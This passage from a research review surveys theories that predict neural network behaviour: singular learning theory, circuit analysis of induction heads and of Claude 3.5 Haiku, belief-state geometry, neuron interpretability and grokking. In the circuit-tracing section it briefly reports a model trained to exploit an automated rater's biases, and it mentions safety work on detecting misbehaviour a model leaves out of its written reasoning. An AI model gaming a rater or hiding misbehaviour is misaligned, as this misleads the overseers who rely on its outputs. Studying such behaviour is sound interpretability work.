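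If the theory describes the same structure, a component that matters more should also be more tightly constrained. Ji and colleagues measured the average curvature of the loss with respect to each component's weights, a simple quantity closely related to the LLC. They compared how this curvature changed from one checkpoint to the next with how the damage from removing the component changed. After they controlled for the overall loss, the size of the weights and the training step, the median rank correlation across the 144 components was 0.51.

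Most of that agreement comes from a trend across the whole model. When they compared each component's curvature with the typical damage curve for all components, instead of its own, the correlation was 0.50. Curvature was therefore a much better guide to when bracket-matching was developing in the model than to which component was responsible.

They also counted the constrained directions for each component, which is closer to the LLC itself. This count was more specific. Changes in the count had a median correlation with changes in the damage of 0.47 across the 118 components outside the circuit, but only 0.09 across the 26 components in it. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component grows stronger along directions that the data already constrain, so its influence grows without changing the count. If that is right, the count is least informative about circuit components, which interpretability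 researchers most want to find.

### When the sampler moves too far

Ji and colleagues also found a problem with the standard estimator. At the usual settings, the sampler moved each of Pythia-1B's weights by several times its typical size. This changed the model's predictions, so the sampler was no longer measuring the neighbourhood of the trained solution. When the weights were pulled back hard enough to keep the predictions intact, the estimate depended almost entirely on the pull.

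They replaced the sampler's path with random displacements small enough to leave the predictions almost unchanged. Within that region, the loss was very nearly a bowl, and the leading correction to the bowl shape was typically about 0.03% of the estimate. Watanabe's theory differs from classical statistics partly in how it treats directions where the loss is not bowl-shaped, and that treatment added almost nothing here. The count of constrained directions also kept growing as they measured at finer resolution, with no sign of levelling off. The LLC is defined as the value this count approaches at infinitely fine resolution, so they had no single number to report for Pythia-1B.

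The older estimates can be defended as useful even if they are inaccurate. At the final checkpoint, one sampler's estimates ranked the 144 components in roughly the same order as the damage from removing them, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation fell to 0.16 on natural text containing brackets, although Ji and colleagues had not identified the circuit on such text. The wandering sampler tracked the model learning to represent the distance back to the unmatched opening bracket, which none of the local measurements did. It may be detecting something real about the wider landscape, but its estimates would then need a different theoretical justification.

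### Bayesian learning and gradient descent

Watanabe's theorems describe Bayesian learning, but engineers train networks by gradient descent. A Bayesian learner considers all weight settings at once, while gradient descent follows one path from one starting point and may never reach the most probable region. The missing switch from pentagon to hexagon is one example, and the bracket networks may be another. If two rules have equal loss and their LLCs differ by only 2, the formula makes the simpler rule about 10⁸ times as probable at 10,000 examples, so nearly every network should learn it. But the networks trained on the original data learned a mixture of rules.

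Defenders have partial replies. Levine cites work that derives gradient descent and several other optimisers as approximations to a single Bayesian rule. Wang and Murfet call the match between Bayesian learning and gradient descent a hypothesis. They count their own results as evidence for it, because data chosen with a Bayesian calculation changed what gradient descent learned. That evidence suggests that the two kinds of learning tend in the same direction, but they could still differ greatly in degree. Levine proposes studying the connection in deep linear networks, where mathematicians can calculate both sides. An early obstacle is that these networks' training plateaus lie near saddle points, where the loss can still fall in some directions and the usual definition of the LLC does not apply.

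### Whether it explains generalisation

Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, doubted the significance of the whole programme, focusing on its claim to explain why networks generalise. The formula λ/n holds for a Bayesian learner with a great deal of data and a model that can represent the truth exactly, but engineers want to know why a network with far more weights than examples does well on photographs or text. That depends on why the functions with low λ in these networks resemble the patterns in real data, which the theorem does not explain because it takes the network and the data as given.

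Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, replied that the theory addresses a different question from the one most people ask, and that nothing prevents researchers from extending it. He listed generalisation from limited data and double descent among the topics it does not yet cover. Another defender, in the discussion under *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, thought that the theory informally removes the mystery, but granted that several technical points still need rigorous mathematical treatment. Both concede that the existing theorems do not settle the matter.

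*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, a forum essay, raises a related objection. It accepts that the formula becomes exact with infinite data but argues that its errors in a large network could be enormous with any realistic amount. The formula also counts a direction as free only if the loss is exactly flat along it. Suppose the loss rises by only a millionth when a weight moves by 1. With 10,000 examples that direction is effectively free, but with a billion it is tightly constrained and adds ½ to the count. The effective complexity of a network with millions of nearly flat directions therefore changes with the amount of data, much as Ji and colleagues found in Pythia-1B.

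Even if a theory could perfectly identify the solution with the lowest coefficient, that solution might not be the one the engineers intended. Levine gives the example of a video-game agent trained to collect a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, and when researchers moved it, the agent still ran to the right. Moving right may be a less complex rule than collecting the coin, in which case the free-energy formula would favour it.

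## Circuit-level accounts: predicting from mechanisms inside the network

Researchers moved the coin to find out which rule the coin agent had learned. In principle, they could also have looked inside the network and worked out how it chose its moves. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to do this by identifying a network's circuits, the sets of components that together carry out a particular computation.

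An accurate description of a circuit should support predictions, such as how the output will change when a researcher removes part of the circuit, what the network will do on untested inputs, or what a different network will learn. A description can get one of these predictions right and another wrong, and researchers have tested the effects of removal far more often than anything else.

### How researchers find and test a circuit

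For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this list and adds to it. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. MLP blocks, made of units that interpretability researchers call neurons, then process each token's list separately. These researchers mostly use "feature" for an internal quantity that tracks something a person can name, such as whether the text is in French.

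Researchers usually start by looking for components that are active when a behaviour occurs. Activity is weak evidence that a component causes the behaviour, since a component may respond to French without affecting anything the model writes. Researchers therefore remove a component by setting its output to zero or to its average, or replace its output with the value it had on another input, and check whether the model's answer changes.

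*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) examines small transformers that look up a label given earlier in the input, so that after "A 0 B 1 A" the right answer is 0. Removing the first-layer heads while holding the second layer's attention at its normal values lowered accuracy only from 99.99% to 99.98%. The first-layer heads therefore add almost nothing to the answer directly. Instead, they supply information that the second-layer heads need. Removing them without holding the second layer's attention fixed would not have separated these two roles.

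### Removing induction heads

The second-layer heads in that model are induction heads, which also appeared in the last section's 3-million-weight model. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) asked how much of a language model's in-context learning these heads account for. They defined in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text, and tracked it through the training of 34 transformers.

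In models with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models cannot form them and never showed the jump.

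Induction heads and in-context learning may appear together because of a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues removed heads one at a time, more than 50,000 times in all. In small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning came from the induction heads. Removing them might easily have left most of the ability intact, which would have counted against the hypothesis.

The evidence is weaker for larger models. Olsson and colleagues did not test removing heads from their full-scale models and had only about 15 snapshots of each one's training. They also pointed out that the jump might mark when layers start working together, which would allow many other mechanisms to form at the same time. Biderman and colleagues cite later findings that complicate the link, namely that in-context learning can be confined to an early stage of training and that models rely less on induction heads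 for a task as they memorise it in their weights.

### Interventions in a commercial model

In larger models, researchers cannot define the part to remove so simply. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They replaced its MLP blocks with a substitute trained to imitate them using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then used the method described in the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*, which produces a graph for each prompt of which features strengthen or weaken which others on the way to the output.

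The graph describes the substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about the real one. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which together with "capital" features led to "Austin". It also showed a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in Claude itself and activated California features, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

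When Claude writes a rhyming couplet, features for a possible final word are often active at the line break before the second line. Lindsey and colleagues injected the features for "rabbit" or "green" at that point in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. They also studied a model trained to exploit the known biases of an automated rater. In one conversation, 42% of its continuations brought up calling the emergency services and 56% encouraged the user to vote. Suppressing the features related to the rater's biases reduced these figures to 6% and 0%.

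Lindsey and colleagues labelled the features before measuring their effects, so they could not relabel a feature to suit the result. But they did not preregister any hypotheses, and the published cases are the ones that worked. The method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Some of the checks could not have failed, because the procedure holds the earlier layers at the values that the graph implies. They therefore put most weight on changes in the model's output.

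Some interventions also required unnaturally strong activations. For example, the synonym features had to be set to six times their normal strength to make the model give a synonym instead of an antonym. Activations that strong may put the network in a state that no ordinary input produces.

### Errors foreseen from a mechanism

Predicting behaviour on new inputs is harder, because the researcher can no longer alter the network to produce the result. In an early success, *Activation Atlas* (Carter et al., 2019) mapped the visual patterns that an image classifier's layers respond to and showed which patterns counted towards which class. Noodles counted towards "wok" and against "frying pan", and when the researchers pasted noodles into a picture of a frying pan, the network labelled it a wok. The map also suggested that the class "great white shark" relied on something resembling the stitching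 on a baseball, and adding a baseball to a picture of a grey whale made the network label it a great white shark. Few people would have thought to try these combinations without the map. But the examples were selected by hand, so they do not show how often predictions made from such a map would be wrong.

According to Lindsey and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by two routes at once. One estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other works out that it ends in 5, because one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Only 95 fits both. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the 1, the method taught in school. Someone who relied on that explanation would expect the wrong kinds of error. If the rough estimate is too far off, the two-route mechanism should give answers that are wrong by exactly ten.

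The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also unexpectedly active on a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the year of publication can be calculated from the volume number and the year the journal started. Replacing this feature with the one for adding two 9s changed the model's predicted year from 1995 to 1998, as the account of simple sums implied.

Nikankin and colleagues proposed a more general version in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), based on smaller open models. They found that these models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single procedure. Individual neurons recognise a pattern in the problem and promote the answers that fit it. One neuron, for example, raises the probability of answers such as 5, 05 and 005. The model gives the right answer because many such neurons support it. To test this, they removed the neurons whose rules applied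 to a given sum, which harmed performance more than removing the same number of other important neurons. The account therefore predicts which sums the model will get wrong when particular neurons are missing. It also implies that accuracy should fall where the rules no longer single out one answer, whereas a model that carried digits properly could handle longer numbers.

### Proving accuracy from a circuit

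A few researchers have used circuits to make claims about every possible input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to find the largest of a short list of numbers (*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2024). Four numbers, each with 64 possible values, give 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, inputs. Running the network on all of them gives its exact accuracy, but this becomes impossible as the lists get longer.

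The network attends most to the largest number in the list and copies whatever it attends to. A proof can therefore group the inputs by their largest number and check, for each group, whether the other numbers could change the answer in the worst case. This takes far fewer steps than running every input, and it gives a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy.

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 such proof strategies and applied them to 151 networks trained from different random seeds. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful descriptions gave tighter guarantees. The main obstacle was noise in the weights that no description explained. For example, if a calculation has 100 leftover terms of size about 0.01 with random signs, they usually add up to about 0.1, but a short proof has to allow for the worst case, a total of 1. These worst-case errors compound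 from one step to the next and may make the guarantee too weak to be useful.

A proof is a strict test of an explanation because errors and omissions in the explanation weaken the guarantee about the network's accuracy. The proof gives a lower limit on accuracy, not a forecast, and so far the method has worked only on very small networks with simple tasks.

### Predicting what another network will learn

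Olsson and colleagues also used the induction circuit to predict what a different architecture would learn. To continue a repeated sequence, an induction head needs information about which token came before each earlier token. A head in an earlier layer normally supplies this, so a one-layer model cannot have induction heads. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each token's key, the vector an attention head uses to find it, could also include information about the previous token. If induction heads were the main mechanism of in-context learning, one-layer models should now show the jump in that ability, and deeper models might show it earlier. If they were only one of several mechanisms, only part of the improvement should shift. One-layer models did show the jump, and deeper models showed it earlier. The prediction concerned average loss and gave the direction of the change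 but not its size.

Whether networks of the same design learn the same algorithm is a separate question. Researchers have tested it mainly on small networks that learn group operations, such as combining shuffles. Five cards can be shuffled in 120 ways. The network receives two of these shuffles, a and b, and has to name the single shuffle that has the same effect as one followed by the other.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed one algorithm for all such tasks. They extended an earlier analysis of a network that adds numbers on a clock face, which the next section covers. In their account, the network represents each shuffle by a matrix ρ, chosen so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the shuffles. It then scores every candidate answer c by

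score(c) = trace(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c)⁻¹)

The trace, which is the sum of the diagonal entries, is largest when the product is the identity matrix, as it is for the right answer. Networks trained on several groups appeared to follow this algorithm. But most groups have several suitable families of matrices, and which families a network learned, and in what order, varied with the random seed.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) reached a different conclusion about networks that combine shuffles of five or six objects. In their reading, neurons sort the shuffles into classes called cosets, such as all the shuffles that send the first object to third place. Each class rules out many possible answers, and the network combines this information. The results of their interventions inside the networks did not fit the matrix account.

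A simplified calculation shows how two competent teams could differ. Suppose the matrix algorithm uses the most natural 4×4 matrices for five cards, and the coset algorithm scores each candidate by the number of cards it sends to the right place.

| Candidate answers | Cards in the right place | Coset score | Matrix score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the right answer) | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 10 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
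| 20 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 45 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 44 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The scores always differ by exactly 1, so no experiment on the network's outputs could tell these two algorithms apart, and the evidence has to come from the network's components.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, found structure in these networks that both earlier teams had missed. They turned each explanation into a proof, as Gross and colleagues had done. The two earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee of accuracy. The new one guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, using about a thirtieth of the computation needed to check every input. For the other 55%, the explanation was incomplete or the unexplained noise was too large.

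Circuit-level accounts therefore have a mixed record of predicting other networks. The general family of algorithm carries over from one seed to the next better than the details do, and even the description of the family changed twice in about two years. Other theories try to predict which circuits will form from how efficiently the circuits use the weights or how often the data require them. The later sections on grokking and scaling laws cover these theories.

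### Belief-state geometry

While these accounts all begin with a trained network, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) began with the data in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in Their Residual Stream*. They used computational mechanics, a theory of optimal prediction that predates transformers, to calculate a shape that should appear in a network's activations, the numbers it computes on an input.

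Suppose a machine flips one of two coins, coin A with a 90% chance of heads and coin B with a 10% chance. After each flip it switches coins with probability 10%. An observer sees only the flips. To predict them as well as possible, the observer tracks one number, the probability that the machine now holds coin A, and updates it with Bayes' rule. It starts at 0.5. After one head it rises to 0.82, and after a second to 0.88. If the second flip is a tail instead, it falls to 0.37. This number is the observer's belief state, and it contains all the information from past flips that helps predict future ones.

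With three hidden states instead of two, the belief state is a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. For the process that Shai and colleagues chose, the belief states an observer can reach form a fractal. They trained a small transformer to predict the process's next symbol, then fitted a linear map from its activations to the triangle. The mapped activations formed the same fractal.

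By the standard of the first section, this is close to an ideal prediction. The shape came from a calculation that used no measurements of any network, and it concerned internal structure, which theories rarely predict. Shai and colleagues had to fit the linear map, but a map with a few hundred coefficients at most cannot produce a fractal from tens of thousands of unrelated points. A more serious reservation is that a network must track the belief state in some form to predict this process well, because the next symbol's probabilities depend directly on it. The theory does not explain why the network should store it in a form that a linear map can read. Shai and colleagues partly answered this with a second process, in which different belief states can give the same probabilities for the next symbol. The transformer still represented these states differently, although it was trained only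 to predict the next symbol.

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, predicted how a network should depart from ideal Bayesian updating. Bayes' rule updates the belief one symbol at a time, but a single attention layer adds up separate contributions from all the earlier symbols at once. They rewrote the equations with this restriction and derived the attention pattern and the distorted representation shape that one-layer transformers should have. Their trained networks matched both predictions.

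The calculation requires the exact process that generates the data. Shai, Piotrowski and their colleagues wrote their own processes, but nobody can write down the one that generates English text.

### Single models and plausible stories

Biderman and colleagues object that most circuit studies examine a single model, often at a single point in its training. A researcher who finds a circuit in GPT-2 Small usually does not know whether GPT-2 Medium has it, or whether GPT-2 Small would have it if trained from another seed. As a warning, they also cite experiments on image classifiers, which found that neurons responding to only one class of image harmed performance and were left over from early in training. Such neurons had earlier seemed a promising way to understand a network.

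An explanation can also look convincing when there is nothing to explain. A sparse autoencoder, a popular tool, is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. It produces plausible features even for a transformer with random weights, which has learned nothing. In the language model BERT, neurons that seemed to encode a simple concept on one dataset did not do so reliably on others. Biderman and colleagues propose testing each explanation on inputs where the supposed mechanism still applies but shortcuts fail.

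Interventions answer part of this objection, because a label that merely looked plausible would give no reason to expect "Sacramento" when the California features are active. But *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) shows that interventions can also mislead. Many of them assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, and that pushing further along it gives more of the same concept. Hewitt found a single direction that made a language model do four different tasks at four different strengths, and two directions that each produced their own task but together produced an unrelated one. Hewitt trained these directions for the purpose, so ordinary features may behave more predictably, but the result is a reason for caution about interventions at six times normal strength.

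### The return to single neurons

Much of the field turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed too hard to interpret. One neuron in an image classifier, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing each feature with its own combination of neurons. If so, researchers have to separate the features before they can trace a circuit. The features they find depend on the tool and can differ even between autoencoders trained from different random seeds.

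In October 2026, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argued that the original evidence for superposition, some of which Cammarata had helped to produce, had been misread. After ordinary improvements to the architecture of that image classifier, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, up from almost none. In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, treating a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found about 1.7% of the neurons in a language model interpretable.

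Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to growth during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", went on to detect "diy" and later responded to "do it yourself", which contains neither string. Such a neuron looks arbitrary to someone who sees only the finished network. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations the rater includes and on what counts as one job.

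Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed with measurements on a larger mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents describe each neuron and tested whether the descriptions predicted its behavior. Given a description, a second model was 95% accurate at distinguishing passages on which the neuron fires from random text. This test is easy because random text usually differs from those passages in many ways. In a harder test, the agents could write new passages that activated a neuron more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text.

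In the same month, Anthropic published a related argument by Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which looked at what a neuron adds to the output instead of what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model adds "John" to the output both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the fourth Gospel, inputs that otherwise seem unrelated. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they used single neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

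These results fit earlier work on circuits. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that describing circuits with neurons takes as few parts as describing them with autoencoder features. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, offers a theoretical reason. Packing features together creates interference, and a network needs to pack them much more in the residual stream, which all its layers share, than in the neurons. If this is right, both sides are partly right, because they looked at different parts of the transformer.

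Tigges and colleagues measured only one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the test on 23, measuring how many neurons each model needs per token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Each neuron may well have a clear job, but a circuit with hundreds of thousands of parts would be hard to use for prediction. Nobody outside Goodfire, the company where Cammarata and Tigges work, had yet published a check of the 90% estimate, though inneratom-ai planned one.

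For years, the main goal of Anthropic's interpretability team was to break models down completely into parts that people can understand. Lindsey (2026) wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model does not mention in its written reasoning and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes.

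## Grokking: several theories of one phenomenon

The analysis of shuffles in the last section grew out of research on a one-layer transformer that adds numbers on a clock face. Researchers studied how that transformer works because it learned in an odd way. It fitted its training data early on, failed on nearly everything else for thousands more passes through the data, and then quickly reached near-perfect accuracy on examples it had never seen. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. Kernel theory, statistical mechanics, singular learning theory and circuit analysis have each produced an explanation, and because the experiments take little compute, theorists have tested several of them on the same kinds of network.

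### The original result

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to fill in the blanks in arithmetic tables. Most of the tables used arithmetic modulo 97, which keeps only the remainder after division by 97, so 60 + 50 = 13. The transformers received each number as an unrelated symbol and could learn its properties only from the training equations.

In the most extreme run, the network learned division from half of the table. It got nearly all its training equations right within 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the other half stayed close to chance until about step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to catch up. The delay shrank sharply with more data, and with large training sets the two accuracies rose almost together. On a table of shuffles of five objects, Power and colleagues trained the network on between 25% and 30% of the entries and found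 that each percentage point they removed raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. Going from 30% to 25% therefore makes that time five to eight times longer.

Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, more than halved the amount of data needed compared with most other changes to training. But the million-step run used no weight decay, which later became a problem for several theories.

### An algorithm that grows before the jump

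Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and weight decay. They found that it turns each number into a rotation. Adding two numbers then means making one rotation after the other, as on a clock face. The network does this at several speeds at once and scores each candidate answer c by

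score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

In their main network, k takes the five values 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which they call key frequencies. Every cosine equals 1 at the right answer. The table shows why one frequency would not be enough. It weights the five frequencies equally, which the real network does only roughly.

| Candidate answer | Score from k = 14 alone | Score from all five |
|---|---|---|
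| Correct | 1 | 5 |
| Wrong by 1 | 0.71 | −1.97 |
| Wrong by 8 | 0.998 | 1.40 |

Removing any one of the key frequencies from the network's output raised the loss significantly. Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output was mostly noise.

Nanda and colleagues then used these frequencies to examine earlier stages of training. They measured the loss with only the key frequencies kept, and the training loss with those frequencies removed. Until about epoch 1,400, the network memorised its training data without using the frequencies. From then until about epoch 9,400, it relied on them more and more, while its ordinary training and test losses hardly changed. The general algorithm was therefore in place well before the jump. Test loss fell only in the last stage, up to epoch 14,000, as weight decay removed what remained of the memorised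 answers.

Nanda and colleagues had to read the five frequencies off the finished network first, so this discovery about its internal structure could not have served as a forecast. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, measures of this kind are typically worked out from the finished network too. Nanda and colleagues also said that they had no method for predicting when the jump would come.

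### Why memorising becomes expensive

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, asked why training would replace a solution that already fits every training example. A classifier gives each possible answer a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Once the right answer has the highest logit on every training example, the network can still reduce its loss by scaling up all its logits, which raises the probability of the right answer. Larger logits require larger weights, which weight decay penalises. Training therefore favours the mechanism that produces the largest logits for a given size of weights, a property Varma and colleagues call efficiency.

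Varma and colleagues assume that the network can hold two kinds of circuit, one that memorises the training examples and one that computes the answer by a general rule. Adding a training example doesn't affect the general circuit, which already gets that example right, but the memorising circuit needs extra weight to store it. Suppose that, for logits of a given size, the general circuit has a weight penalty of 100 units whatever the size of the training set, and the memorising circuit has a penalty of 0.1 units per example. The memorising circuit's penalty is then 50 units with 500 examples and 300 with 3,000. The two circuits have equal penalties at 1,000 examples, which Varma and colleagues call the critical dataset size.

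This explains which circuit the network should end up using, but not why it should take so long to get there. For that, the general circuit also has to be slower to learn. Varma and colleagues simulated two competing circuits and reproduced grokking when the general circuit was both slower to learn and more efficient. When they made it equally fast, the delay disappeared, and when they made it less efficient, the test loss never fell. They did not explain why general circuits are slow to learn in real networks. For the simulation, they borrowed the idea that a general circuit has several parts that are useless without one another, while a network can memorise one example at a time.

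### Four predictions and their tests

Varma and colleagues derived four predictions and tested them mainly on one-layer transformers that add modulo 113.

The first was that a memorising circuit should become less efficient as the dataset grows, while a general one should not. They trained some networks on random labels, which contain no rule to find, so that these networks could only memorise. To get networks that only use the rule, they trained on large datasets and checked that more than 95% of the output came from the clock-face algorithm. As the dataset grew, logits of a given size required larger weights in the memorising networks but not in the general ones, although efficiency in the general ones varied a good deal with the random seed.

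Their second prediction was a new phenomenon, which they named ungrokking. If a network that has grokked continues training on a subset smaller than the critical size, memorising becomes the more efficient solution again, and the network should return to it. They trained networks on all 12,769 sums until the networks made no errors, then continued on small subsets. With a few hundred examples, accuracy on the other sums collapsed while accuracy on the subset stayed perfect. The drop was sharp, occurring within a narrow range of subset sizes, as predicted.

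The networks lost the general rule because they were trained on fewer of the old examples, with no new ones added. This differs from catastrophic forgetting, known since the 1980s, in which networks forget old tasks when they learn new ones.

The third prediction was that the strength of weight decay should not affect how much a network forgets. Stronger weight decay increases the penalty on both circuits but does not change which one has the smaller penalty. The curves for different strengths overlapped almost perfectly. Varma and colleagues repeated the ungrokking experiments on nine other tasks, and the transition point was independent of weight decay in most of them.

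The fourth prediction was semi-grokking, in which test accuracy rises late but only part of the way. This might happen near the critical size, where the two circuits are about equally efficient and the network could end up with a mixture of both. The theory did not strictly require this. In an interview with Daniel Filan, Varma explained that the outcome depends on how fast logits grow with the weights. If they grow faster than the square of the weights, training should put all the weight into the more efficient circuit. Otherwise, it should divide the weight between the two. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 examples, and at least 6 clearly ended with middling accuracy. They suspected that many of these would have grokked fully with more time.

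Ungrokking is the most impressive of the four results. Varma and colleagues knew of no earlier report of it, and they derived it from an argument meant to explain the opposite effect. The prediction also concerns behaviour, specifically how a network answers unseen questions. But they published the prediction and the test together, so there is no public record that the prediction came first. They also did not predict the critical size itself, as Varma confirmed in the interview.

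Ungrokked networks reached about 70% accuracy with subsets of 800–1,000 examples, but a network trained from scratch needed about 2,000 to do the same. Varma and colleagues concluded that the theory's single critical dataset size is too simple, because a network's starting point affects which circuits it finds.

### A threshold from counting equations

More than a year earlier, in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) had used a different argument to calculate a critical amount of data. They studied a network that learns ordinary addition of the digits 0 to 9. It gives each digit an adjustable position, adds the positions of the two digits, and passes the result to a second network, the decoder, which outputs the answer.

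Suppose the training data include both 6 + 8 and 5 + 9. The decoder must answer 14 to both, and if it never gives the same answer for two different sums of positions, the positions of 6 and 8 must have the same sum as those of 5 and 9. Each such pair of examples gives an equation, and with enough equations the only solution is to space the ten digits evenly along a line. The network then gets unseen sums right, as long as their total appeared in training.

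Counting equations gives a rough estimate of the threshold. Moving or stretching the whole line changes nothing, so eight independent equations fix the positions of ten digits. A random 22 of the 55 different pairs of digits (40%) cover about 14 different totals on average, which gives about eight equations. A random 16 give fewer than five. Liu and colleagues' full calculation gave a threshold of about 40%, and their trained networks changed behaviour at about the same fraction. The theory also implies that the network takes longer to find the right positions as the amount of data falls towards the threshold, which Power and colleagues had already observed. The calculation matched this trend but not the exact times.

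This result is more precise than the one from circuit efficiency because it involved no fitting to the networks. But it depends on a network designed to add positions, and the calculation describes an ideal decoder.

Liu and colleagues argued that the delay occurs when the decoder learns much faster than the embeddings, so that it memorises the training sums before the embeddings become orderly. If so, constraining the decoder should shorten the delay. With heavy dropout, a transformer that normally grokked generalised in under 1,000 steps, with no visible delay. They therefore saw grokking as a result of badly chosen training settings.

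Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, explained grokking by the initial size of the weights. In their account, a network can fit its training data with weights of almost any size above a minimum, but it does well on new data only within a middle range. A network that starts with very large weights fits the training data immediately and generalises later, when weight decay has shrunk its weights into that range. By changing the initial weights, they made networks grok on images, text and molecules, and removed grokking from arithmetic tasks.

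### From lazy to rich training

Weight decay cannot be the whole explanation for grokking. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) gives counterexamples, including a two-layer network trained to add modulo 23 by plain gradient descent without weight decay. The network grokked even though its weights grew throughout training.

In one theory of grokking, the network begins with lazy training, in which its features barely change, and fits the training data as well as its initial features allow. If those features suit the task badly, the network does poorly on new data. But the features slowly change, and test loss falls once they match the task.

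To make this precise, they studied a two-layer network whose target is the square of a weighted sum of D inputs. With its initial kernel, the network would need on the order of D² examples to learn the target, while a network that learns features needs on the order of D. Grokking should therefore occur when the number of examples is between these limits. With less data the network never generalises, and with much more data test loss falls along with training loss. Their experiments showed all three cases.

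The theory also gives a way to control the delay. Multiplying the network's output by a larger constant α makes training lazier, as Chizat and colleagues had found. Kumar and colleagues varied α while adjusting the learning rate so that training always began at the same speed. A large α lengthened the delay and a small one removed it. Changing α also controlled the delay in the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, which used a different architecture and optimiser, and on MNIST.

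In another experiment they used random inputs and changed only the labels. When the labels matched the initial kernel's eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, training and test loss fell together. When they used the 70th eigenvector, the network grokked, and with the 100th it never generalised. This is a good test because they used the theory to construct a task on which a network would grok.

Later work adds weight decay to this account. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) divides training into two phases. The first is fast and ends near the kernel solution. In the second, slower phase, the network still fits the data but drifts towards solutions with smaller weights. Weight decay speeds up the second phase, and without it the jump in test performance usually comes much later and is less sharp. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025)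 attributes grokking to initial weights that are too large relative to the target. Shrinking the initial weights or the output, or enlarging the target, can remove the delay.

Kumar and colleagues did not calculate exactly how much data or time a network needs in order to grok. They also found the role of optimisers such as Adam hard to explain.

### Phase transitions and basins

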